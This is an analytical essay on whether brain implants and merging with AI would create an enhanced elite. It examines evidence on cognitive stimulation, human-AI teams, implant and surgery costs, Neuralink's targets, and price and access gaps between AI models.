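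Electrical stimulation through the scalp has had mixed results. In 2015 Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of healthy people who received a single session of weak direct current and found no reliable effect on cognition. Alternating current, which researchers tune to the brain's own rhythms, looks more promising. Grover and colleagues (2023) reviewed 102 studies with nearly 2,900 participants, some healthy and some with psychiatric or neurological conditions, and found modest to moderate improvements in memory, attention and reasoning. These are averages over laboratory tasks, often done soon after the stimulation, so they provide little evidence about whether people would perform better in work such as law.

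Electrodes inside the brain might do more because they reach the relevant cells directly. The evidence comes from people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate their seizures. Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) recorded from 25 such patients while they studied lists of words, and stimulated the temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, only when the recordings predicted that a patient was about to forget. Recall improved by about 15 per cent. Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and the region next to it, which are central to memory, in 49 patients and made their memory worse. So the place and timing of stimulation matter a great deal. The successful method also worked by helping patients when they were likely to forget, so people who have fewer such lapses have less to gain.

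None of this comes close to the doubled working memory of the imaginary lawyers and surgeons in a future like Harari's. Larger effects may be possible, since current implants were built for other purposes and AI may speed up neuroscience. But skills also have to be learned. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose skill depends on particular hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes, so a copy of the pianist's brain activity would not fit another person's body. A device might shorten the practice without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether facts or concepts could be written into a brain, which would matter most to a lawyer. No implant does this today.

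### The same AI on a phone

If implants only connect the brain to AI and never improve the brain itself, nearly all the added intelligence would be in the AI, and people without implants could use the same AI on a phone.

Dictating a 30-word question to an AI at 150 words a minute takes 12 seconds, and reading a 300-word reply at a normal speed takes about 75 seconds. An implant that sent the question instantly, which is far beyond anything that exists, would shorten the exchange from 87 seconds to 75. Over 40 such questions a day, the user would save eight minutes. Some people would pay for that, but it would hardly put them in a different class from everyone else.

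An implant that wrote the answer into the brain could save more time if the person could understand it faster than by reading. Zheng and Meister's limit gives reason to doubt this, because it applies to perception and memory as well as speech. The person would also have to decide whether the answer is right.

The implant would also let a surgeon consult an AI without putting down the instruments, and a negotiator do so without the other side noticing. Secret help could make a big difference in an examination or a poker game. These advantages shrink as rivals get the same device or the organisers learn to detect it, and a well-hidden earpiece already provides part of them. Rich people have always been able to hire good assistants, who give them similar advantages.

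### Does the person add anything?

Merging with AI can keep people useful only if a person joined to an AI does better than the AI alone, and people have tested this longest in chess.

In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), Harari uses the example of chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of humans and computers, known as centaurs, for a while outplayed both humans and computers playing alone. Harari then describes AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in four hours in 2017 and played a hundred games against one of the strongest existing programs without losing any. Today's engines are so strong that a grandmaster on a centaur team who overrules the computer is usually making a mistake.

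One result from the centaur years, when people could still add something to a computer's play, is also evidence against the expectation of an enhanced elite. Kasparov wrote in 2010 about an online chess tournament in which players could use any help they liked. Grandmasters with powerful computers entered, but two American amateurs with three ordinary machines won. They were better at deciding which computer to consult and when to trust it, a skill that neither rank nor expensive hardware guaranteed.

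Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it may be a special case. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 on tasks that ranged from spotting fake reviews to diagnosing disease. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding the AI helped when people were better at the task, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better. The combination did better on creative tasks such as writing than on decisions, although few of the experiments covered creative tasks.

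The same pattern appears in medicine with more recent chatbots. Goh and colleagues (2024) asked 50 doctors to work through difficult cases and gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it, so the doctors who did have it made little use of its ability.

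A larger experiment by Bean and colleagues (2025) comes closer to testing the bandwidth argument. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Chatbots that received the full description named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same chatbots named one less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Information was lost between person and machine, as Musk would expect, but this happened because people left out symptoms they didn't know were important or failed to pick the right suggestion out of several. A faster connection would have carried the same incomplete question. An AI that asks better follow-up questions would help more, and it would help someone using a phone as much as someone with an implant.

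All these experiments used models much weaker than today's. Stronger models outperform people at more tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that on such tasks human involvement made the results worse on average. A person may still help by knowing things about a client or a neighbourhood that no AI has been told, and somebody has to decide what the work is for. When asked what use people would be to a superintelligence, Musk similarly suggested to Fridman that they could serve as a "source of will". But people don't need a brain implant to want things, and poor people can do this as well as rich people.

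### What kind of advantage could found a caste

A biological caste in the full sense would require an implant that greatly improves healthy people's judgement or learning, outside the laboratory as well as in it. No implant tested so far comes close. Even such a device would set its owners apart only until AI surpassed them too. In chess, computers surpassed teams of humans and computers something like ten or fifteen years after Deep Blue.

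Access to better AI is a more plausible source of advantage than a brain implant. If one company's executives use a model that is a year ahead of everyone else's, they can outperform equally clever rivals with nothing more than a keyboard. They would lose that advantage as soon as they lost access to the model. They would be powerful, but they wouldn't be a biologically distinct class, and a law restricting brain implants wouldn't limit their power.

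## Would merger become cheap enough for everyone?

If an implant made healthy people much more capable, its price would largely decide who could have one. Technology leaders usually answer the fear of an enhanced elite by predicting that this price would collapse. They argue that new technology is expensive only while it works badly and is cheap by the time it works well. That describes mobile phones quite accurately, but the price of getting an implant would also include surgery.

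### Expensive while it works badly

In 2014 Joseph Ting, who taught at a school of public health in Queensland, wrote to Kurzweil that enhanced people might outdo, outlive and even exploit those who couldn't afford to join them. *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014) includes the letter and Kurzweil's answer. Kurzweil wrote that information technology has a deflation rate of about 50 per cent, so the same computing soon costs half as much. Fifteen years earlier only the wealthy could afford mobile phones, and by 2014 the world had about six billion of them. He also expected 3D printing to make physical devices almost free. Ting replied with a separate objection, that the cheap versions would stay worse.

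Kurzweil has long used phones as an example of how technology spreads to most people. In Press and Appearances' *Where tech and philosophy collide* (2009), he said that three billion people had one and that six billion would in a couple of years, which turned out to be roughly right. He repeated the argument to the Guardian in 2024, when about three quarters of the world's people had a phone. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'* quotes him as saying, "This issue goes away over time." On this view, the rich help everyone else by paying to test the bad early versions.

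Martine Rothblatt, who launched the Sirius satellite radio project, argues that sellers would want the price to fall. Her essay, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), is about "mindclones", digital copies of a person's mind. She argues that technology always democratizes, because people want whatever makes other people's lives better, and companies and governments gain by supplying it. Serving an extra software customer also costs almost nothing. Satellite radio eventually cost about two billion dollars. Sirius could have sold it to a few rich people for a million dollars a year each, but it charged around $10 a month, and with 20 million listeners the project cost only $100 per listener.

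Rothblatt's argument is harder to dismiss than Kurzweil's because it doesn't depend on a trend continuing. A company that could sell an upgrade to three billion people but sold it only to billionaires would be forgoing a large profit. Anyone who predicts a lasting elite has to explain why no company would sell to the other customers.

Her example of heart transplants is weaker, though. She counts them as a democratized technology because thousands of poor and middle-class people get one each year. That isn't many for an operation that surgeons first performed in 1967, and the number stays low because every patient needs a donor heart and a surgical team. A mindclone would be mostly software, so its costs could be spread over many users, as with satellite radio, but an implant would require an operation for every customer.

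In August 2020 Musk said Neuralink's device would be "quite expensive" at first, but that he wanted to get the price, including the operation, down to a few thousand dollars, "similar to Lasik", the laser surgery that corrects eyesight (CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People*). Zafar (2020), in *Neuralink To Bring Down Cost Of Implant, Surgery To Few Thousand Dollars*, gives two of his reasons: Neuralink could use chips already mass-produced for watches and other wearables, and a robot would help finish the operation within an hour, without general anaesthetic. By 2024 Musk was talking about $1,000 to $2,000.

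### Electronics and surgery

Suppose an implant costs $40,000 today, of which $10,000 is electronics and $30,000 is surgery, including the staff, the operating theatre and the hospital stay. The electronics halve in price every year, as Kurzweil would expect, while surgery gets 2 per cent cheaper each year. After *t* years the total is

price = $10,000 × 0.5^t + $30,000 × 0.98^t.

| Years from now | Electronics | Surgery | Total |
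|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| 5 | $312 | $27,118 | $27,430 |
| 10 | $10 | $24,512 | $24,522 |
| 20 | 1 cent | $20,028 | $20,028 |

After ten years the electronics cost about $10, but the buyer still pays roughly $24,500, almost all of it for the surgery. Even free electronics would take only a quarter off the original price. If the price of the surgery kept falling at this rate, it would take about 94 years to reach $4,500, roughly what Americans pay for LASIK on both eyes.

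These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how the cost is split between the device and everything else. *Direct Cost of Parkinson's Disease* breaks down the real cost of deep brain stimulation (DBS), the electrode treatment for Parkinson's symptoms. The first year cost an average of 32,363 euros per patient. The device accounted for half of that, the operating theatre for a third and the hospital stay for 12 per cent. If the device halved in price every year and everything else fell by 2 per cent a year, the bill would be about 13,200 euros after ten years. That is a much larger fall than in the invented case, but nearly all of the remaining bill would be the hospital's share.

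A price of $24,500 would not by itself limit implants to an elite. Americans on ordinary incomes buy cars that cost more, and many students borrow more for a degree. If an implant raised a person's earnings by $5,000 a year, it would pay for itself in about five years, and banks would probably lend the money. An expensive upgrade could therefore spread widely in a rich country, as long as people there had jobs in which it could raise their wages.

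The price would fall much further if a robot did the whole operation, or if the device needed no operation. In the next table, the robot's operation costs $6,000 and a device that needs no surgery costs $500 to fit. Both charges fall by 2 per cent a year, and the price of the electronics changes as before.

| | Today | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surgery | $40,000 | $27,430 | $24,520 |
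| Fully robotic surgery | $16,000 | $5,740 | $4,910 |
| No surgery | $10,500 | $760 | $420 |

On these assumptions, the robot would bring the implant's price close to that of LASIK, so Musk's comparison could hold. That depends far more on automating the operation than on making chips cheaper.

Robots would also help with the number of operations. Rothblatt notes that mobile phones went from a million sales in 1987 to three billion owners in 2009. Spreading implants that fast would take about 136 million operations a year. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* reports that low- and middle-income countries have at most 0.37 neurosurgeons per 100,000 people. At that rate, a country of 100 million would have 370. If each did nothing but implants and completed 500 a year, they would need about 540 years to reach everybody. A robot that did one operation an hour, 16 hours a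 day, 350 days a year, would complete 5,600 a year. About 24,000 such robots, a large but not absurd number, could match the spread of the phone.

Neuralink's robot doesn't yet replace the surgeon. Vance (2023), in *Elon Musk's Brain Implant Startup Is Ready to Start Surgery*, describes a plan in which preparation and opening the skull take a couple of hours, and the robot then does the most delicate part, placing 64 threads, in about 25 minutes. Musk pressed his engineers to manage without a human surgeon, and Citizen Digital's *Neuralink plans 'high-volume' brain implant production by 2026, Musk says* reports that he promised an entirely automated procedure in 2026. In June of that year, for the first time in its trials, Neuralink inserted threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, which should simplify the operation because the dura is left intact. Even so, Silverman,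 writing in November, mentions the robot only as the tool that inserts the threads.

Devices that avoid opening the skull already exist, but they get a weaker signal. The company Synchron slides a stent-shaped electrode into the brain through a blood vessel. Its users could browse the web and send WhatsApp messages by 2022, according to Vance, but the device can't sit right against the neurons, and a doctor still has to put it in. Headsets need no doctor, but the one tested against a computer mouse was far slower. Kurzweil's confidence about price depends on nanorobots that would also avoid surgery, but nobody has built them.

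### Phones, eyes, ears and brains

The price of LASIK supports Musk's case less than he suggests. American surgeons charged about $2,000 an eye in the late 1990s and $1,600 in 2002, according to CRSToday, a trade magazine for eye surgeons. The average in 2026 is about $2,246, according to All About Vision's *How Much Does LASIK Eye Surgery Cost?*. *Beyond the Price Tag*, from the American Refractive Surgery Council, an industry group, compares $4,360 in 1998 with about $4,492 today, evidently for both eyes. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the price of LASIK has fallen by almost half after inflation. That fall took 28 years, at a little over 2 per cent a year, whereas at Kurzweil's rate it would have taken one year.

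LASIK also started near its present price. It shows that surgeons can make a living charging $4,500 for an operation, but not that the price of a $40,000 operation can fall to that level.

Cochlear implants are a closer comparison because they combine electronics with surgery and lifelong care. *Tele-Audiology*, a review of remote hearing care, found that the market had grown exponentially over two or three decades without a matching fall in the price per implant. An American without insurance pays $40,000 to $60,000 in total, according to *Equitable access to cochlear implants*. In developing countries the technology can cost up to 30 times a person's yearly income. By 2022 about a million people had received an implant, while some 50 million had severe to profound hearing loss, though not all of them would be suitable patients. Contrary to Kurzweil's rule, these devices work well and are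 still expensive.

The price of a cochlear implant can fall quickly. In December 2024 the Chinese government bought about 11,000 of them in a single round, and the average price dropped from over 200,000 yuan to about 50,000, or $6,900 (Xinhua, *China's latest bulk procurement of medical consumables brings hope to many*, 2024). Three foreign and two Chinese companies won contracts (Guo, *Cochlear Implant Prices Drop 75%*, 2024). Manufacturing costs had not suddenly fallen, yet these companies were willing to sell at the lower price, so much of the old price had presumably gone to profit and distribution.

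This is better evidence for cheap implants than the history of the phone, because it involves a device surgically implanted in the head. But it required a government to negotiate on behalf of deaf patients. China's 2025 pricing guidelines already cover brain-computer interfaces, according to CGTN (2025), but a state that negotiates for deaf children may not do the same for professionals who want a better memory.

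Deep brain stimulation (DBS) involves brain surgery, and US regulators first approved it in 1997. *Comparison of Globus Pallidus Interna and Subthalamic Nucleus in Deep Brain Stimulation* gives the average cost of the procedure in an American study as about $39,000. Zhang, Ramirez-Zamora and colleagues (2020) report in *An International Survey of Deep Brain Stimulation Utilization in Asia and Oceania* that fewer than 2 per cent of eligible Parkinson's patients worldwide get it.

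The same survey shows how much local competition can expand access to DBS. About 312 people in China received it between 1998 and 2003, and roughly 1,700 between 2003 and 2009. Then Chinese companies began selling cheaper devices, and more than 15,000 patients have had the operation since. India, with a similar population, was doing only about 450 operations a year, and most patients there paid for the treatment themselves. *Can Continuous Levodopa Delivery Be Achieved* estimates that a rechargeable device costs an Indian patient $1,833 to $2,444 a year over 15 years, including the operation and maintenance. The paper puts the average Indian salary at $1,660 to $2,680.

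*A systematic review of health disparities research in deep brain stimulation surgery* found that richer patients in several countries were more likely to get DBS. But money isn't the only obstacle. When Zhang and colleagues asked 29 specialists what kept patients away, 69 per cent named a lack of referrals, 59 per cent fear of brain surgery and 41 per cent the cost. Only 5 to 10 per cent of eligible adults have cochlear implants, even in developed countries, according to *Patient preferences for Remote cochlear implant management*.

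Healthy people would have less to gain from brain surgery than these patients and the same reasons to fear it. Many people without an implant might therefore have turned one down. They could still fall behind, but not because they were too poor to buy one.

### Why some prices fall

These products differ mainly in how much skilled work each customer needs. A phone leaves the factory ready to use. CRSToday's list of LASIK costs includes the laser and its maintenance, staff, marketing and a fee for each procedure. Brain surgery takes a team several hours, and the team's wages tend to rise with everyone else's.

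Hospitals do get better at implanting the devices. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Movement Disorders in Spain* found that between 2002 and 2019 the typical stay after implantation fell from 12 days to six, and deaths in hospital became very rare. But if the stay makes up only 12 per cent of the bill, as in the European cost study, halving it again would save about 6 per cent. Paying for the operation also doesn't increase the number of surgeons. *Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease in Brazil* (Munhoz, 2026) describes structural barriers that keep patients from getting DBS in time, even though a public system offers it.

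AI could make implants much cheaper by doing the surgical team's work, but that would also bring the redundancy that Harari fears. The argument that prices will fall is therefore strongest in a world where many people have lost the wages they would use to buy an implant.

Regulation and development add costs that don't depend much on the number of patients. *Integrating Computational Modelling into the Ecosystem of Cochlear Implantation* attributes the high price of cochlear implants partly to rigorous testing and the cost of running the companies that make them. Acoustics Today (2019) adds the cost of supporting clinics. Rothblatt's radio arithmetic also applies to implants. Neuralink had raised $1.3 billion by 2025, according to Health Tech World's *Neuralink targets 20,000 brain chip patients by 2031*. That is $65,000 per patient if spread over 20,000 patients, but $1,300 if spread over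 a million.

LASIK patients generally pay for themselves and can compare clinics, so surgeons have to charge what people can afford. Insured patients have less reason to ask what a device costs. Healthy people would probably have to buy an enhancement with their own money, which would push its price towards what they could afford. Today's medical prices may therefore overstate what enhancements would cost. However, a company would have some trouble charging insurers $50,000 for an implant while selling the same one to healthy customers for $5,000, because the insurers would soon notice.

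Patents can keep out the kind of competitor that made DBS more common in China, usually for about 20 years, but they don't always keep prices high. Phones are full of patented parts, yet several companies own enough patents to compete with one another. The same may happen with brain implants, since Vance counts 37 companies in the field that raised money in 2022. If one of them got far ahead and patented the essential parts, buyers might have to wait for the patents to expire before prices fell.

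### What Neuralink told its investors

Neuralink's own cost estimate is more encouraging than the invented example of a $40,000 implant. Before its first human operation, the company estimated that each surgery would cost about $10,500, including examinations, parts and labour, and planned to charge insurers about $40,000 (Vance). If the estimate is right, the operation accounts for only about a quarter of the price, and a company that wanted a mass market could sell the implant for little more than $10,500.

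The estimate came with a schedule, and Neuralink has fallen well behind it.

| | Operations planned for the year | Planned total by year's end | People implanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 3 (by February 2025) |
| 2025 | 27 | 38 | 21 (by January 2026) |
| 2026 | 79 | 117 | more than 30 (by November 2026) |
| 2027 | 499 | 616 | |
| 2030 | 22,204 | | |

In 2025 the company carried out about 18 of the 27 operations it had planned. Musk had promised "high-volume production" for 2026, but the total grew by only about ten between January and November. Clinical trials have to go slowly, and Vance describes unrealistic timetables as one of Musk's favourite management techniques, so the delay doesn't show that the technology has failed. But it does affect the price, because a factory and a fleet of robots are cheap per patient only if there are many patients.

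By July 2025 Neuralink had a new plan that aimed for 20,000 implants a year and at least $1 billion in revenue by 2031, according to Reuters' *Neuralink targets $1 billion revenue by 2031, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). Health Tech World reports interim targets of 2,000 operations a year once regulators approve the first product, expected by 2029, and 10,000 in 2030. The target for 2030 had therefore fallen by more than half. Medical Device Network reports that the plan assumes $50,000 per operation, which is more than before.

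A billion dollars from 20,000 operations is also $50,000 each, so Neuralink told investors that it could grow tenfold between 2029 and 2031 without lowering its price. The company called the $50,000 figure conservative, and it applies to insured patients, not to healthy people paying for themselves. Still, it is more than ten times the price of LASIK, and five years before investors were given it, Musk had told the public to expect a price similar to LASIK's.

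### Paying to keep an implant

LASIK has no maintenance costs, according to the University of Rochester Medical Center, but an implant costs money for as long as its owner uses it. In the European study of DBS, surgeons replaced the battery unit after 4.8 years, and each year after the first cost an average of 1,295 euros. People with cochlear implants need a check-up every six or twelve months for life. DBS patients recover part of the cost by spending less on drugs, but a healthy person would have no such saving.

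Better hardware can remove some of these costs. *Budget impact analysis of deep brain stimulation devices with different longevity* found that patients with non-rechargeable devices would spend an average of 13.6 days in hospital by their fourth replacement, while those with rechargeable devices would have spent none on replacements. Neuralink's battery recharges wirelessly through a special baseball cap, so users should not need surgery each time it runs flat.

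Upgrading an implant, unlike upgrading a phone, would require another operation. Neuralink has already replaced the implants in a couple of its monkeys with newer models. A person who bought the hypothetical $40,000 implant and replaced it after five and ten years would spend about $92,000 in all, more than $80,000 of it on surgery. With the fully robotic operation, the total would be about $26,600.

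Software might be cheap by comparison. Kurzweil told Science Friday that the cloud gets twice as fast every year for the same money, and merged minds would rent much of their intelligence there. Subscriptions can be cheap when millions of people share the cost, as with satellite radio. But someone with threads in the cortex couldn't cancel as easily as a radio listener or switch companies as easily as a phone user, so a company could sell the implant at a loss and make its money on the monthly fee. A fee of $100 a month would total $12,000 over ten years, more than Neuralink's estimate for the operation.

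Price alone probably wouldn't restrict implants to a tiny elite in rich countries, especially if robots take over the surgery, but it could in poor ones. *Tele-Audiology* cites a recommendation that hearing technology should cost no more than 3 per cent of average national income per person, which was about $1,977 in the United States and less than $27 in Ethiopia. Musk's lowest target, $1,000, is well below the American limit but more than 37 times the Ethiopian one, which probably wouldn't cover even the sterile supplies for one brain operation.

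## Would later or weaker versions leave most people behind?

A falling price gets an upgrade to more people, but they may not all get the same version. In the second letter in Ting and Kurzweil, Joseph Ting accepted Kurzweil's point that phones had reached poor countries, but said that the average customer in sub-Saharan Africa could afford only something like a Nokia that couldn't go online, not the latest iPhone. He added that even a good phone was less useful there because data networks were slow and patchy.

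Ting expected both the best and the cheapest enhancements to improve, but the gap between them to remain. Rich people want to be ahead of others and will pay for it, so companies will always have a reason to sell them something better. A collapse in prices doesn't answer this objection, because whether most people are left behind depends on how long they wait for each version and how much better the newest one gets in the meantime.

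### How far ahead the leaders stay

Imagine that the ability an upgrade provides doubles every *D* years, and that most people get each version *L* years after the first buyers. *L* is the access lag. The leaders are then always using something *L* years newer, and ability has doubled *L*/*D* times in those years, so

lead = 2^(L/D).

| Access lag (L) | Doubling time (D) | Leaders' advantage |
|---|---|---|
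| 5 years | 1 year | 32 times |
| 5 years | 10 years | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1 year | 1.2 times |

These numbers are only illustrative. No implant has yet enhanced a healthy person's thinking, so nobody has measured how quickly enhanced ability would double, and it isn't clear what it would mean to have 32 times somebody else's judgement. But the numbers do show that a five-year wait for most people is not an objection by itself, because the harm depends on how fast the enhancements improve. A wait that is only a nuisance when progress is slow may leave people unable to compete at all when it is fast.

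The ratio between the leaders' ability and most people's stays the same as long as *L* and *D* do, but the absolute gap keeps growing. In the fastest case, most people go from 1 unit of ability to 32 in five years, while the leaders go from 32 to 1,024. Most people would be far better off than before, but further behind the leaders. Kurzweil's comparison of most people with their own past is therefore accurate, and so is Ting's comparison of them with the leaders.

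### Old versions are cheap because better ones exist

Kurzweil's optimism about price depends on fast progress, but fast progress also increases what the leaders can buy. If computing halves in price every year, someone who can spend a sixteenth of what the leaders spend has to wait four years for today's best version. By then the leaders' money buys 16 times as much as it does today. If the price halved every six months, the wait would be two years, but the leaders would still be 16 times ahead.

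On these assumptions, the lead equals the ratio between the two budgets, whatever the speed of progress. Faster progress shortens the wait but makes people fall further behind in each year of waiting, and these effects cancel out exactly.

They don't cancel out when people are waiting for something other than a lower price, such as a surgeon, a regulator or the end of a patent. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whose book *Beyond Humanity?* (2011) defends biomedical enhancement, argues that drugs which improve thinking would become cheap once their patents expired. In *Allen Buchanan* (2012), a review of the book, Anomaly doubts that this is enough. If biotechnology advances quickly and people start from unequal positions, the gap could widen even though every drug eventually reaches the poor. The formula supports Anomaly. With a 20-year patent, the people who can pay stay four times ahead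 if the doubling time is ten years, and 16 times ahead if it is five.

A ceiling on useful ability would change this. A phone screen sharper than the eye can resolve is no better to look at, so once cheap phones have sharp enough screens, richer customers can't buy one that looks sharper. In the next table, an upgrade's performance doubles every year and most people wait five years, but performance above 100 units is of no use to anyone.

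| Year | Leaders | Most people | Leaders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 32 times |
| 7 | 100 | 4 | 25 times |
| 10 | 100 | 32 | 3 times |
| 12 | 100 | 100 | none |

The laboratories may keep improving the product after year seven, but the leaders gain nothing from the improvements, and five years later everybody has caught up.

The brain may impose a ceiling of this kind on implants. If Zheng and Meister are right that human behaviour carries only about ten bits per second, an implant that carries a million is no better for its owner than one that carries ten. The AI it connects to has no such limit, although for many everyday jobs extra intelligence already adds little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for "a thousand household uses", but recommends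 Fable for long or very difficult tasks. The ceiling therefore depends on the work. An assistant can be as good as anyone needs at writing a letter of complaint even though a better one would still help in physics or corporate law, the kinds of work in which an elite would be competing.

### Yesterday's upgrade

Rapid progress is also a problem for early buyers. *Yesterday's Child* (2019), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, makes this argument about gene editing. A child is stuck with the best edits available at conception, while children conceived later get better ones. If the technology kept improving, enhanced people could be out of date by the time they looked for their first job.

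Sparrow is mainly concerned with what it would be like to be obsolete, but the argument also weakens the prediction of a stable upper caste. If most families get each edit five years after the rich, an ordinary child born ten years after a rich one has edits that are five years newer. Rich families as a whole could stay ahead by buying the latest edits for each generation, as Silver's GenRich do, but their adults would keep facing younger, more able competitors from ordinary families.

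Being able to replace an implant does little for someone who can afford only one operation. If implants double in ability every five years, a person who buys the newest one and keeps it for ten years starts level with the leaders and ends up with a quarter of their ability. A loan might cover the first operation, but a divide could easily reappear when the second or third is due.

### If everyone had the same version

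Even if everyone got an upgrade at the same time, it might disappoint people, because part of what they want is an advantage over others. This makes the upgrade partly a positional good, whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. If only one of five colleagues competing for a promotion has an implant that improves memory, it may well decide who gets the promotion. That advantage disappears if all five have the implant, because there is still only one promotion, and all of them have had to undergo brain surgery.

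Competition also makes small leads matter more than they appear to in the table. In a contest with a single winner, an advantage of 1.2 times may be enough to win nearly every time. Anomaly points out that small differences in height, intelligence and humour can already bring large gains in wealth, opportunities and choice of partner.

Buchanan replies that people with greater abilities can win contests, but they also produce things that others can use. Having more people as inventive as Albert Einstein or Steve Jobs would make many others better off without taking anything from them. Some enhancements also become more valuable as more people have them, which Buchanan calls network effects. Anomaly gives the example of a stronger immune system. People who have one are less likely to infect others, so people without the enhancement benefit too.

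Buchanan is clearly right that enhancement isn't zero-sum overall. The immune system is an easy case, though, because resisting flu doesn't help anyone beat others to a job. Better memory or reasoning would give people an advantage over others, but it would also produce benefits that others share. A chemist with an implant might take a post that a colleague wanted and then discover a drug that saves the colleague's life. The colleague could be better off on balance and still be shut out of chemistry. Buchanan's reply is therefore more convincing about living standards than about status, and Harari's fear of a caste is largely about status and power.

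Branford (2021), in *Enhancing Human Lives*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy from Munich, grants Buchanan that everyone would have access to enhancements but still expects the results to be underwhelming. In Branford's thought experiment, each person sits alone in a box and works out what would improve their life. Many choose better cognition because it would win them a promotion or let them finish work earlier, which is sensible if nobody else changes. An international body gives it to all of them, and they leave their boxes. The promotion is no easier to get, because their rivals have the same enhancement. They don't finish work earlier either if employers expect more work from people who can do more.

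Total output would rise, and Branford accepts that governments would like that, but thinks the network effects would mostly benefit people who own businesses. This seems too strong, since employees are also patients and customers, and they would benefit from better medicines and cheaper goods. When schools taught nearly everyone to read, reading stopped being much of an advantage in getting a job, yet few people would want to go back. Branford is more convincing about wages and working hours, because how much of the extra output reaches employees depends on their bargaining power. The thesis claims only that handing out the technology isn't enough, just as laptops won't improve a village school without reliable electricity. It doesn't present these points as a decisive case against enhancement.

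Ted Chiang's short story "It's 2059, and the Rich Kids Are Still Winning", which the New York Times published in 2019, imagines scientists giving children from poor families free genetic modifications to raise their intelligence. The children's IQs go up, but they don't get ahead because society still favours the rich. In a passage that Boing Boing reproduces, the narrator compares being genetically engineered to having an Ivy League MBA, since both make a candidate "a safe bet for hiring" without proving that the candidate is any good. Affluent parents in the story often buy their children extra height too, because people tend to see tall colleagues as better leaders.

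Chiang's rich children win through money and prestige, nearly the opposite of Harari's prediction that the rich would win by actually becoming more capable. Chiang's story is fiction, but employers do use credentials as a shortcut for judging ability, and an expensive enhancement could become a credential whether or not it worked. The interviewer in Son's imagined Seoul, who reads out the model of an applicant's chip, may be mistaking the model for proof of ability. A cheaper implant that worked just as well would not help that applicant much if it came from the wrong manufacturer.

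### AI services as a present test

No implant on sale provides a test of these arguments, but AI services provide a test of some of them. Companies sell AI at very different prices and replace it every few months, and people use it to become more capable.

The access lag for the models themselves is short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models, whose weights companies keep private. Raschka takes each open model's score on a progress index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best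 American open model, was 177 days behind.

This lag hasn't shrunk steadily. When their weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Still, a lag of 93 days is close to the mildest case in the first table, where the leaders are 1.2 times as capable. With that lag, they would be twice as capable only if ability doubled every three months.

The real lag is probably somewhat longer. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, and a company's own staff could use those. Test scores may also overstate how good open models are. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its main intelligence index so that 60 per cent of it uses tests with private questions or answers. On the new index, the best open model trailed the best closed one by 12 points instead of 3. Developers can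 tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the old index may have understated the gap. However, the new index also tests partly different skills, which could explain some of the change.

A model that anyone may download also costs money to run. The largest ones need computers that few households own, so most people would rent the computers, and running costs differ greatly between weak and strong models. The next table combines prices from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* for four models, all running at their highest setting.

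| Model | Intelligence index | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember (Meta) | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36 | $0.41 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 44 | $6.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65 | $26.54 |

A task costs about 190 times as much with Fable as with Ember. Twenty dollars would pay for about 140 of these tasks with Ember, but not for one with Fable. The tasks are demanding, taking Fable 44 minutes each on average, so an ordinary question costs far less. But this is still the gap that Ting described, in which everyone can have an AI and the best one is a different product.

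How much people lose by using Ember, the cheaper model, depends on what they need. On a test of automation, it scored 68.1 per cent, level with Muse Wonder, which costs about 50 times as much. Its main weakness is knowledge. On a factual test, it answered 21.1 per cent of the questions correctly and declined to answer 64 per cent. An experienced lawyer who already knows the facts might hardly notice this gap, but somebody who can't afford a lawyer would notice it at once. Top models are also getting cheaper. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 costs considerably less than Fable 5.1 did.

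### Three months for the model, four years for its users

Many people don't use even cheap or free AI. Microsoft draws on usage data from its own products to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who have used generative AI. Its figures for the rich countries of the Global North and the mostly poorer countries of the Global South come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and from a later report that IT之家's *微软报告* (2026) summarises.

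| Period | North | South | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

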